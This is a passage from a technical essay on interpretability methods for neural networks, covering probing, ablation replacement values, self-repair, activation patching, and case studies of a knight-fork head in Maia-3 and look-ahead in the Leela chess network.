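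The method can also destroy far more than the property it targets. To erase grammatical roles, it removed 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and needed to remove 779. Removing that many random directions leaves nothing of a 768-dimensional vector, which would explain why the random control did more damage than the real removal. The random control also did more damage for a finer set of parts of speech.

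They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the average activation for that label minus the average for all the others. After it removed 41 directions instead of 779, a probe could hardly recover grammatical roles, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5%. Removing 41 random directions left accuracy at 94.0%. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, reduced accuracy to 86.8%. BERT therefore uses grammatical roles, but most of the original 87-point drop came from removing other information along with them.

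Even a precise method removes whatever correlates with the property. Elazar and colleagues note that a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role. They tried to check for such losses by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its output stage, but they acknowledge that BERT could use the labels to make up for losing something else.

### Whether the probe found the right direction

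Researchers can also change a property by moving the activations along the probe's direction w, but a direction that predicts a property well need not be one the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found this with ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a weighted sum without a penalty. If the activations vary independently along two directions, the weight for each is its covariance with the property divided by its variance. Suppose the network uses a direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, which gets a weight of 0.5. Another direction, which the network does not use, has a variance of only 0.0001 and by chance a covariance of 0.0002. Its weight is 2, so the probe points mostly along the unused direction. This barely affects the probe's predictions, because the activations vary so little along that direction.

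Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the two weights become 0.495 and 0.02. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, ridge probes found nearly the same direction as a method that chooses a direction by the effect of editing it.

However, a penalty does not guarantee the right direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that detects whether statements are true in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. The experimenters split the activations into features and ablated groups of equal size. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe's weights alone did not show which features belonged to which group.

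### Chess concepts from shuffled starting positions

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) introduced a chess transformer that plays without search. It reads a position and a possible move as text, then rates the move by assigning it to one of 128 bins. It rates every legal move this way and plays the best. The largest version has 270 million weights and an Elo rating of about 2750 in ordinary chess. It is much weaker at Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns are shuffled at the start, making memorised openings useless.

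Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, asked whether this network's representations of strategic concepts carry over to Chess960. The six concepts they chose included control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They trained three kinds of probe on standard positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions, which strong players had labelled.

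In the early layers, 2 and 5, the probes typically classified about 70% to 85% of standard positions correctly. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had dropped to between 50% and 65%. Accuracy was lower in Chess960 for every concept and every kind of probe. For knight outposts, the accuracy of the best kind of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall loss as 10% to 20%, but the individual drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and its deeper layers drift away from human concepts.

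The results don't establish either conclusion. A probe is a classifier and can take shortcuts too. If outposts in the standard positions tend to be on a few central squares, the probe may have learned those squares and so failed in Chess960, even if the network recognises outposts everywhere on the board. Training new probes on Chess960 alone did not help, but 240 positions is a small training set for a probe that reads 1,024 activations.

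The high accuracy in early layers may also have a simple explanation. The network's input included the move it had chosen, and two of the six concepts are the advance of pawns on one side of the board. If the chosen move advances the a-pawn, a probe can guess the label from the move alone. A probe trained on the raw input would have shown how much of the accuracy this explains, but Lomasov and colleagues report no such baseline, nor one for an untrained network. We should also expect accuracy to decline in later layers if the network turns the concepts into an estimate of the move's value and no longer needs them separately.

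### Pinned or merely aligned

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examined the same network with better controls, looking at absolute pins, in which the piece behind the pinned one is the king. Suppose White's king is on e1, a white knight on e4 and a black rook on e8, with nothing else on the file. The knight is pinned. If we add a white pawn on e2, the rook and king are still aligned, but the pawn shields the king, so the knight can move freely.

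A pin requires the king to be aligned with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, and this alignment is a good cue for a pin. If half the positions in a test contain a pin and a fifth of the others contain the alignment without a pin, a network that detects only alignment would classify every pin position and 80% of the others correctly, for an overall accuracy of 90%.

The linear probe for pins scored well above three baselines: a probe on the raw board (a list of yes-or-no entries for each piece and square), a probe on an untrained network, and a probe trained on random labels. A probe for alignment would probably beat them too. Alignment depends jointly on the squares of two pieces, so a linear probe can't easily read it from the raw board. The comparisons can therefore show that the network has computed something, but not that it has computed pins rather than alignment.

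The experimenters next subtracted the average activation in positions without a pin from the average in positions with one, and moved the network's activations along the resulting direction. This clearly changed the network's estimates of how good moves were. But an edit of the same size along a placebo direction, which represented alignment between the king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen whether or not there was a pin, had a larger effect.

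The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the placebo did not work by moving the activations along the pin direction. The result shows that a large change in the output is poor evidence that an edit acted on pins in particular. The network may still use pins but give alignment more weight in its evaluation, since a rook that faces the king can be dangerous even with two pieces in between.

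A random control direction would not have revealed this. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√1024, or 0.03, in magnitude. A random edit therefore hardly moves the activations along any particular direction that the later layers use, so almost any meaningful direction should have a larger effect. A test that separates a relation from its cue needs a control direction that represents the cue.

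The choice of output measure also exaggerated the edit's importance. The edit often shifted the estimate into a different one of the 128 bins but rarely changed the recommended move. If the bins are equally wide, each covers less than one percentage point of winning chances, so a tiny change can shift the estimate into the next bin. An edit that lowers the estimates for three moves from 62%, 55% and 40% to 57%, 50% and 35% changes all three bins, but the first move still has the highest estimate.

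Probe accuracy and the effect of the edit peaked at different layers, both in this network and in a version with 9 million weights. A researcher who used the probe to choose where to edit would have missed the layer where editing has the largest effect.

A more specific test would compare the scores of moves whose value depends on the pin with those of other moves. Suppose Black's bishop in the example can take a white pawn on c5 that only the knight defends. If the knight is pinned, it cannot recapture, and Black wins a pawn. With the extra white pawn on e2, the knight can recapture, and Black loses a bishop for a pawn. Adding the pin direction to the position with the e2 pawn should therefore raise the score of the capture on c5 much more than the scores of Black's other moves, while adding the alignment direction should not.

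## What removing a component shows

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, whereas moving activations along a probe's direction changes one property at a time. Researchers can therefore use ablation to find a component that matters without first guessing what it represents. They make that guess afterwards, when they give the component a name such as "fork detector", and the name often implies more than the ablation tested.

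### What to put in the component's place

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so the researcher has to write something else in its place. The common choices answer different questions:

| Replacement | How well does the network do if the component... |
|---|---|
| Zero | adds nothing at all? |
| Mean of its outputs over a set of inputs | adds the same thing whatever the input? |
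| Resampled: its output on another input, chosen at random | responds to the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual: its output on a matched input | misses only the difference between the two inputs? |
| Optimal: the constant that does the least damage | gives no information about the input, but disturbs the rest as little as possible? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so its result depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of every knight fork and nothing to other moves. Zero ablation lowers a fork's logit by 3. If half of the averaged positions contain forks, the mean is 1.5 and mean ablation lowers the logit by 1.5. If they all contain forks, the mean is 3 and mean ablation leaves the logit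 unchanged, even though the head produces the entire increase.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last method in the table, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest to the original ones. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average, because zero and the mean are constants themselves and the damage from resampling is an average over many constants. But on a test set made up only of forks, the best constant for the head above would also be 3, and the head would again seem useless.

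The choice of replacement value matters most when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others, to test whether those few are enough. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that one transformer kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when the other components' outputs were replaced with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled outputs. The higher figure for zeros has nothing to do with the components that were kept, because it comes from zeroing some of the others that oppose the network's answer.

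### Damage from unnatural activations

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the current input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals unlike any in training.

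Zero can be a particularly misleading value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use pairs of inputs with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one, to put every replacement on a single scale. Let m be the midpoint between a component's activations on the two inputs, and Δ its activation on the other input minus its activation on the current one. A replacement value v then amounts to a dose of

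λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. For the true statement, m is 5 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −5. Later layers then receive a signal for "false" that is five times as far from the midpoint as a false statement would produce, rather than no signal at all.

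Li and Janson measured how much of the damage comes from spoofing in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, Mary hands someone an apple, and the sentence breaks off just before the recipient's name, which should be "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely, since every possible constant may convey some information to later layers.

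Even when each value in a replacement activation is natural, the combination can be one the network would not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc.

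They also found such departures in three widely used kinds of intervention on real networks. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and this pathway may produce the result the researcher hoped for. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that real networks provide no ground truth about which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

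### Later layers that make up for the loss

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is, while compensation by later layers makes it look less important. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a language model with seven billion weights. After an ablation, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

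In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect, called self-repair, for single attention heads. They compared how much ablating a head changed the right answer's logit with the change expected from the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later processing has repaired 0.3.

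Part of this repair needs no backup component. Before the output stage, the network divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the right answer's logit is originally 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without rescaling the change would be −0.5, so a 2% rescaling repairs more than half of the loss. At a ratio of 1.05 the change is +0.23, so removing a helpful head raises the right answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases with zero ablation and estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair.

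Removing a component can have little effect when backup heads compensate for it. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name's lead over the wrong one is originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

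An experimenter who ablated only the backups might conclude that they do nothing. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in any measurement of single components in the intact network. They instead ablate each head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and compare the damage. This is the interaction contrast again, with heads as the factors. The comparison ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact network.

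Ahmad and colleagues dispute that later components react to the loss at all. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they varied the strength of an intervention on one or two important neurons in small steps and measured how much later components contributed to the answer. Within the natural range, these contributions changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on when a signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these counteracted the important neurons even in the intact model. One such component in Gemma lowered the score of the right answer by 2.1 before any intervention and raised it by 3.9 under the strongest intervention.

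On this account, ablation releases opposition that already existed. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and seven heads in GPT-2 small, so this account may not explain every backup effect. Whichever account is right, a small drop after an ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

### The knight-fork head in Maia-3

In three forum posts from July and August 2026, Litman tried to find where Maia-3 recognises knight forks. The posts are one author's work and cover only the smallest version of the network, which has five million weights and eight layers with eight heads each. They are still a useful example because Litman reports each stage of an interpretation that later turned out to be wrong.

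Litman took 500 positions from human games in which a player forked king and queen with a knight, and set the rating input to 2700. Litman then used the logit lens to read the fork's score at 18 depths and recorded where it first passed 2.5, a somewhat arbitrary threshold. In about 92% of positions, this happened just after the attention part of layer 5. For the second-best move on the same boards, the figure was 18%, so layer 5 is not simply where good moves get their scores.

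Litman then edited the boards so that the same knight move no longer forked anything:

| Edit to the board | What the knight move does | Score first passes 2.5 at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | forks king and queen | 92% |
| queen removed | gives check only | 70% |
| king moved | attacks the queen only | 32% |
| both | neither | 6% |

The check accounts for most of the effect, and its strength as a move does not seem to be the reason. Checks are usually strong, but the check was still the network's first choice in only 172 of the 500 edited positions (34%), while 70% passed the threshold at layer 5. Litman therefore suggested that layer 5 scores forcing moves, which demand an immediate reply, rather than strong moves in general.

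A pointless knight move may never reach a score of 2.5, so the 6% may partly reflect low scores at every depth. The edits also change more than the fork. Removing Black's queen leaves White far ahead in material, and some of the knight moves are checkmate with or without the queen.

Litman also used the four boards to calculate the interaction contrast for forks from the logits at each depth. It was near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits at the end. Litman concluded that the network mostly builds a fork's score by adding the contributions of the check and the attack on the queen, but left open whether the final 1.5 was significant.

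A zero contrast does not rule out relational computation. A network can recognise a fork by adding the two attacks and applying a cut-off, and each attack is itself a relation between the knight's square and the target's. If the network registers what a fork achieves, we expect a positive contrast at the end, because a check alone or an attack on the queen alone often wins nothing. But the last layer also tends to raise the scores of strong moves further. If it raises high scores more than low ones, it could turn a sum of two separate effects into a positive contrast without any processing specific to forks.

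To find out which part of layer 5 was responsible, Litman removed the output of one head at a time in 100 fork positions. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average, in the author's units, with a spread of 1.27. Removing any other head in the layer lowered it by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the network's first choice in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other head was removed.

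These figures are strong evidence that the network uses head 5 when it plays knight forks. Removing other heads had little effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation, though head 5's output may be larger than theirs, in which case removing it would disturb the network more. The small effects are weaker evidence that the other heads have no role in forks, because removing a dormant backup would also have little effect.

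### How the fork reading fell

All 100 moves were forks, but they were also all knight moves, checks and threats to the queen, and most were probably the best move on the board. The ablation supports any description that fits all 100 moves. Litman noticed this problem because head 5 attends from each square to the squares a knight's move away, so the last post in the series tested the head on other moves. In the table, a negative number means that removing the head lowered the move's logit, so the head had been supporting the move, and a positive number means that the head had been suppressing it.

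| Move | Change in logit when head 5 is removed |
|---|---|
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Good knight move that makes a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good knight move that attacks nothing new | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that makes a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad knight move that attacks nothing new | +0.78 |
| Empty knight attack on a queen | +0.56 |
| Empty knight attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Empty knight attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
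| Empty knight attack on a pawn | −0.11 |

Removing the head made almost no difference across 250 pawn forks, although a fork detector should matter there because pawn forks involve the same relation between the attacker and its two targets. The head also raises or lowers many knight moves that fork nothing, which a fork detector should not affect. Among the ordinary moves in the four rows for good and bad moves, which exclude captures and checks, the head has its largest effect on pointless ones.

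The post concludes that head 5 supports knight moves that make real threats, more strongly when the threat is more valuable, and suppresses aimless knight moves. A fork of king and queen produced the largest drop because it is the most valuable threat a knight can make.

The new description fits far more of the evidence than the old one, but it also has weaknesses. A move counted as "good" if it was the network's first choice, and as "bad" if it ranked low and had a probability of at most 2%. Any head that affects the scores of knight moves will tend to have raised the moves that ranked first and lowered those that ranked low. Some of the difference in the head's effect on good and bad moves therefore comes from how the moves were selected. The selection can't explain why the head suppresses bad quiet moves more than bad threats, or why pawn forks barely change.

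Saying that the head "suppresses" a move also assumes that zero is a neutral output. Suppose the head lowers the logit of knight moves by 0.3 on average, and its effects add. Replacing its output with its average over knight moves, instead of with zero, would subtract 0.3 from every knight row in the table. Pointless moves would still be positive, at +0.48, but empty attacks on a rook would change from slightly suppressed to slightly supported. The order of the rows is safer evidence than the signs because it would not change.

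The ablations also don't show that head 5 does the grading. A move's logit depends on the vectors at the squares where the piece starts and lands. In one example position, the knight's square drew 23.8% of its mixture in this head from the landing square, 15 times an even share. Earlier layers may have computed what a knight on the landing square would threaten, and the head may only carry the result back to the knight's square. Litman had considered calling it a head that routes information for knight moves, which fits the same results. Replacing the landing square's vector just before layer 5 with one from a board without the threat would help distinguish grading from routing.

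The series has other limits, most of which Litman acknowledges. It uses only one high-skill setting. The positions came from games in which someone played the fork, so forks that people often miss may be rare among them. The rules for picking out threats and empty attacks changed during the work and could still be improved.

### Four steps of evidence

The head in Maia-3 got its first name mainly from an ablation and a readout of the move's score. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks what further evidence would justify such a name, and arranges the tests as a ladder:

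1. Necessity: removing the component damages the behaviour.
2. Decodability: a probe can read information about the task from the component's activation.
3. Same-prompt repair: after an ablation, restoring the component's own activation repairs the damage.
4. Cross-prompt transfer: moving the activation to another prompt makes the network carry out the operation from the first prompt.

Only the fourth step tests whether the activation carries an operation that works in a new context. A component can pass the first three steps by supplying something general that the operation needs, such as a stable representation of the prompt.

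Quirke tested attention heads in three language models with seven to eight billion weights, on simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. A time question might ask what time it is a given number of hours before or after another time. In the model Qwen, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to time questions by 1.875, which cuts its probability to about 15% of its original value. The largest drop for any other type of question was 0.486. Probes identified the type of question from the activations of such selected heads with 77% to 91% accuracy.

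Restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt positions, where the model reads the question, repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions. By this point, it would have been natural to say that the head selects time addition.

For the fourth step, Quirke took the head's activations from an addition question and put them into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.209, making it more than three times as probable. But activations from a question that asked for the same operation as the target in a different form raised the corresponding score by 1.338. Other answers also became more probable, including impossible ones. The patch had carried over general context from the first question rather than an instruction to add.

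The other heads failed in similar ways. In Llama, restoring an ablated head for questions about digits repaired all of the damage from the ablation, but moving the head's activations to another prompt changed the score by only 0.001. None of the heads tested passed all four steps.

Quirke notes limits on what these failures show. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type. It tested attention heads, so feed-forward layers or groups of components working together could still carry an operation from one prompt to another.

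The test might also miss an existing signal. To check this, Quirke added a known task signal to prompts that did not specify a task, and success rose from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the same signal had no effect. In a separate experiment, a tiny transformer learned to add and subtract, and one of its three training runs produced a compact signal for the operation. Editing that signal switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The method can therefore detect some signals that override an instruction, but nobody has shown that it would detect one carried by attention heads in the larger models.

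### What to test before naming a component

An ablation mainly tests the last of the three conditions for relational computation, that the network uses the result. The usual control, removing an equal number of randomly chosen components, can make a general-purpose component look specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the heads and feed-forward blocks most important for each of six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type.

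Removing another task's components did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own, with a difference of only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the components were selected. Sets of individual neurons were much more task-specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples of a task. To support a relational claim, we therefore need to test the effects of removing the same component on other tasks and removing other components on the same task.

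Pawn forks were the most informative extra test in Maia-3 because they keep the relation but change the piece that makes it. A component named after forks should also matter when a bishop or a queen makes the fork, and one named after sameness should matter for shapes and colours that weren't used to find it.

We also need inputs that lack the relation but are otherwise similar. For forks, these should include knight moves that are just as strong but win material another way, since a fork is usually the best move available. The closest match is the example with the knight on e7, but with the queen on b8 instead of c8, because the piece, the landing square and the check stay the same.

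It would be more informative to also remove the head on the boards with only a check, only an attack on the queen, or neither. Suppose removing it caused a drop of 2.9 logits on the fork board, 2.0 with only the check, 1.0 with only the queen attack and 0.1 with neither. The contrast would be 2.9 − 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 0, and the head would be adding up separate threats. If the drops were 2.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the contrast would be 2.5, and the head's contribution would depend on the king and queen together. These figures are invented, but Litman had already made all the boards needed for the experiment.

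Researchers should repeat the comparison with at least one replacement other than zero, such as the head's average output over positions with and without forks. If the head still matters for forks by any piece and has little effect on equally good moves that fork nothing, "fork head" is a reasonable name for its role. To say that the head computes forks, they would also have to show that the information reaching it does not already distinguish forks from other moves.

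## Look-ahead in chess networks and the choice of comparison position

An ablation result can fit many descriptions of what a head does. Activation patching rules out some of them by changing only what differs between two inputs, so its result depends on the second input as much as on the network.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. If the second prompt is the same sentence in Italian, patching finds where the model stores the prompt's language, but it may miss the parts that recall the city, because they may do the same thing in both runs.

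The same holds for the knight fork on e7, with Black's king on g8 and queen on c8:

| Change on the second board | What it means if patching an activation lowers the fork's score |
|---|---|
| Queen moved to b8 | The activation depends on where the queen stands |
| Pawns around the king removed | The activation depends on the pawns around the king |
| Both | The activation depends on at least one of the two |

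The third board would produce the largest effects, but it can't be used to separate the relation from the cue. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that the second prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds of second prompt, which change either the symbol marking the right option or that option's content.

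The choice of comparison input can change the conclusions. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the importance of feed-forward layers for recalling facts peaked clearly around layer 16 when the experimenters corrupted the prompt with random noise, but there was no noticeable peak when they replaced words instead. The effect was smaller in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which compared several ways of editing the input to protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids as if they were text. The number of components that appeared important varied with the edit, but the same core mechanism emerged every time.

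The direction of the patch also affects which components the test detects. In the chess experiments below, researchers copy activations from the altered board into the run on the original board. If a move's score requires two signals together, replacing either one lowers the score, so the test detects both. But when either signal is enough on its own, replacing one changes nothing, so patching in this direction can miss components that have a backup.

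### A weaker network as a filter

Testing whether Leela looks ahead requires a second board that changes the consequences of a move but leaves the obvious cues in place. Jenner and colleagues found such boards automatically with the help of Little Demon 2, a much weaker chess network with about 390,000 weights, roughly 280 times fewer than Leela.

The researchers first used the weaker network to choose the puzzles. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and the weaker network gave each of them at most 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was only one likely continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

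For each puzzle, they then generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a board only if it met three conditions:

1. Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
2. The weaker network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, which would lower a probability of 5% to 4.1%.
3. Leela's evaluation of the position did not improve much. This excludes boards where the move lost its place only because the change made another move extremely good, for example by letting the solver capture a queen.

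From the boards that were left, they chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities the least.

Suppose both networks favour knight moves towards a crowded king. Removing a pawn next to the king would lower the move's score in both, so the second condition would usually exclude that board. Adding a pawn that blocks a checkmate two moves later might change only Leela's choice. The king would then be about as crowded as before, so patching an activation that carries only crowding should have almost no effect.

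But the filter removes only cues that the weaker network uses. Leela may have learned many more, and a board that removes one of those would pass all three conditions. The filtered captions in SugarCrepe had the same weakness.

### Three lines of evidence

In the puzzle introduced earlier, White sacrifices a knight on g6 so that a rook can give checkmate from h4. The altered board differs from the original on h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king on h8. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because it is the only square whose input has changed. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, although the rook does not land there until the third move. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from patching g6, one of the two squares the output stage uses to compute the logit of the knight's move.

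The pattern holds on average over the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, which averaged 0.55. A drop of 0.55 would lower a probability of 50% only to 37%.

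Attention heads must carry the information from h4 to g6 or to the knight's starting square. When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's largest attention weight, out of 4,096, was the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

They then set only this weight to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a remarkably large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, removing this weight mattered less, so other components must also carry information about the third move.

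Jenner and colleagues also identified a second group of heads, of which 22 attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. In puzzles that continue after the third move, they blocked the information leaving that move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. If a rook lands on h4, for example, they blocked h4 in the rook heads. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking a random square, or the same square in heads for other pieces, had little effect. This is the most specific of their causal results because the control with other pieces changes the kind of head but not the square.

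The third line of evidence is the probe mentioned earlier, which found the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, against 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. It copies the form of an attention head. If t is the square where the first move lands and h(y) is the vector at square y, the probe scores each square as

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t))

where U and V are matrices learned in training. The square with the highest score is the prediction.

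The probe is bilinear, so it can combine information from two squares by itself. Its low accuracy on the untrained copy shows that it needs Leela's learned activations to predict accurately, but not that these activations contain a calculated sequence of moves. If the third move is already possible on the current board, the network could mark its landing square as promising without working out the first two moves. A probe trained to find the most promising square for a second attacking piece would be a more demanding control than random weights.

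### Looking ahead or recognising a pattern

A rival explanation is that Leela recognises tactical patterns that happen to span several moves. It may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to win if the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Training would then add exceptions, such as positions where a black piece guards h4 or a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check.

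A network that works this way also needs information about h4. Patching h4 would therefore lower the score of the sacrifice, a head might carry information from h4 to g6, and a probe could predict h4 as the next landing square. These three lines of evidence show that Leela uses information about the later move, but a pattern with enough conditions would use it too.

The two explanations predict different behavior on unfamiliar exceptions. Suppose we removed from the training data every position in which a bishop blocks this kind of checkmate, but kept other bishop moves and other blocks. A network that relies on the pattern would still play the sacrifice when a bishop could block. A network that works out the position after the rook's move could find the block, because it has learned separately how bishops move and how pieces block checks. This test applies the substitution condition for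 relational computation to sequences of moves.

Patterns can also be more or less general. A pattern might cover only g6 and h4, or the mirror image as well, or any rook that gives checkmate on a file opened by a capture. A collection of very general patterns is hard to distinguish from a rule for working out consequences. The best evidence that Leela's patterns are not narrow is that it uses the same attention heads in puzzles involving many different squares. If it had memorised a separate pattern for each case, there would be no obvious reason for the heads to be shared.

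But L12H12 may serve mainly one broad family of tactics. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Only 47% of the original set had this pattern, so the filter greatly increased the share of sacrifices. Nearly all the effects were much weaker in the remaining 17%, about 3,800 puzzles. There, removing the link from the third move to the first had less effect than removing L12H12's other 4,095 weights together, the reverse of the main result.

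Jenner and colleagues also found no comparable patching effect at the square where the opponent's reply lands, even when the first move lands on a different square. They suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the solver's first move look worse. Both explanations are plausible, but a calculation that goes through the moves in order must account for the reply somewhere, and nobody has shown where Leela does so.

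The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because otherwise they would not know which line of moves to look for. Their results therefore do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also excludes puzzles that Leela solves internally but answers wrongly, examples of which Sandmann and colleagues later found.

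Jenner and colleagues also say they do not have a precise description of how Leela looks ahead. They found places where information about a later move matters and some of the heads that carry it, but not the steps that turn a position into an evaluation of that move. They use "look-ahead" to mean following a single line and "search" to mean comparing several lines, which they did not test.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

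Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. It also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while in a "123" puzzle all three squares differ.

This sorting confirms that the mechanism depends on the type of puzzle. L12H12 was the most important head in type 112 puzzles, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73. No single head had a strong effect in type 123 puzzles or in type 122 puzzles, where the second and third moves share a square. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more when it did not.

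The fifth move's landing square had a measurable effect in most groups of five-move puzzles, and the size of the effect followed a pattern similar to the third move's. The effect was largest when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, smaller when the third, fourth and fifth moves all landed on different squares, and smallest when the fifth move landed on the same square as the opponent's fourth move. In some of these groups, L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first move's. A mechanism that responds to the same arrangement of squares at different points in a line is more general than one tied to the first three moves, though Cruz also reports groups that do not fit this pattern.

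The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the square only slightly better than it did on an untrained network. "Up to seven moves ahead", counting both sides' moves, is therefore the furthest look-ahead the experiments detected in 2,200 selected puzzles, not a depth Leela reliably reaches.

Cruz also tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line. The test required puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally, each followed by a different and predictable continuation. Only about 600 of the roughly four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. When Cruz patched the square of the third move in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

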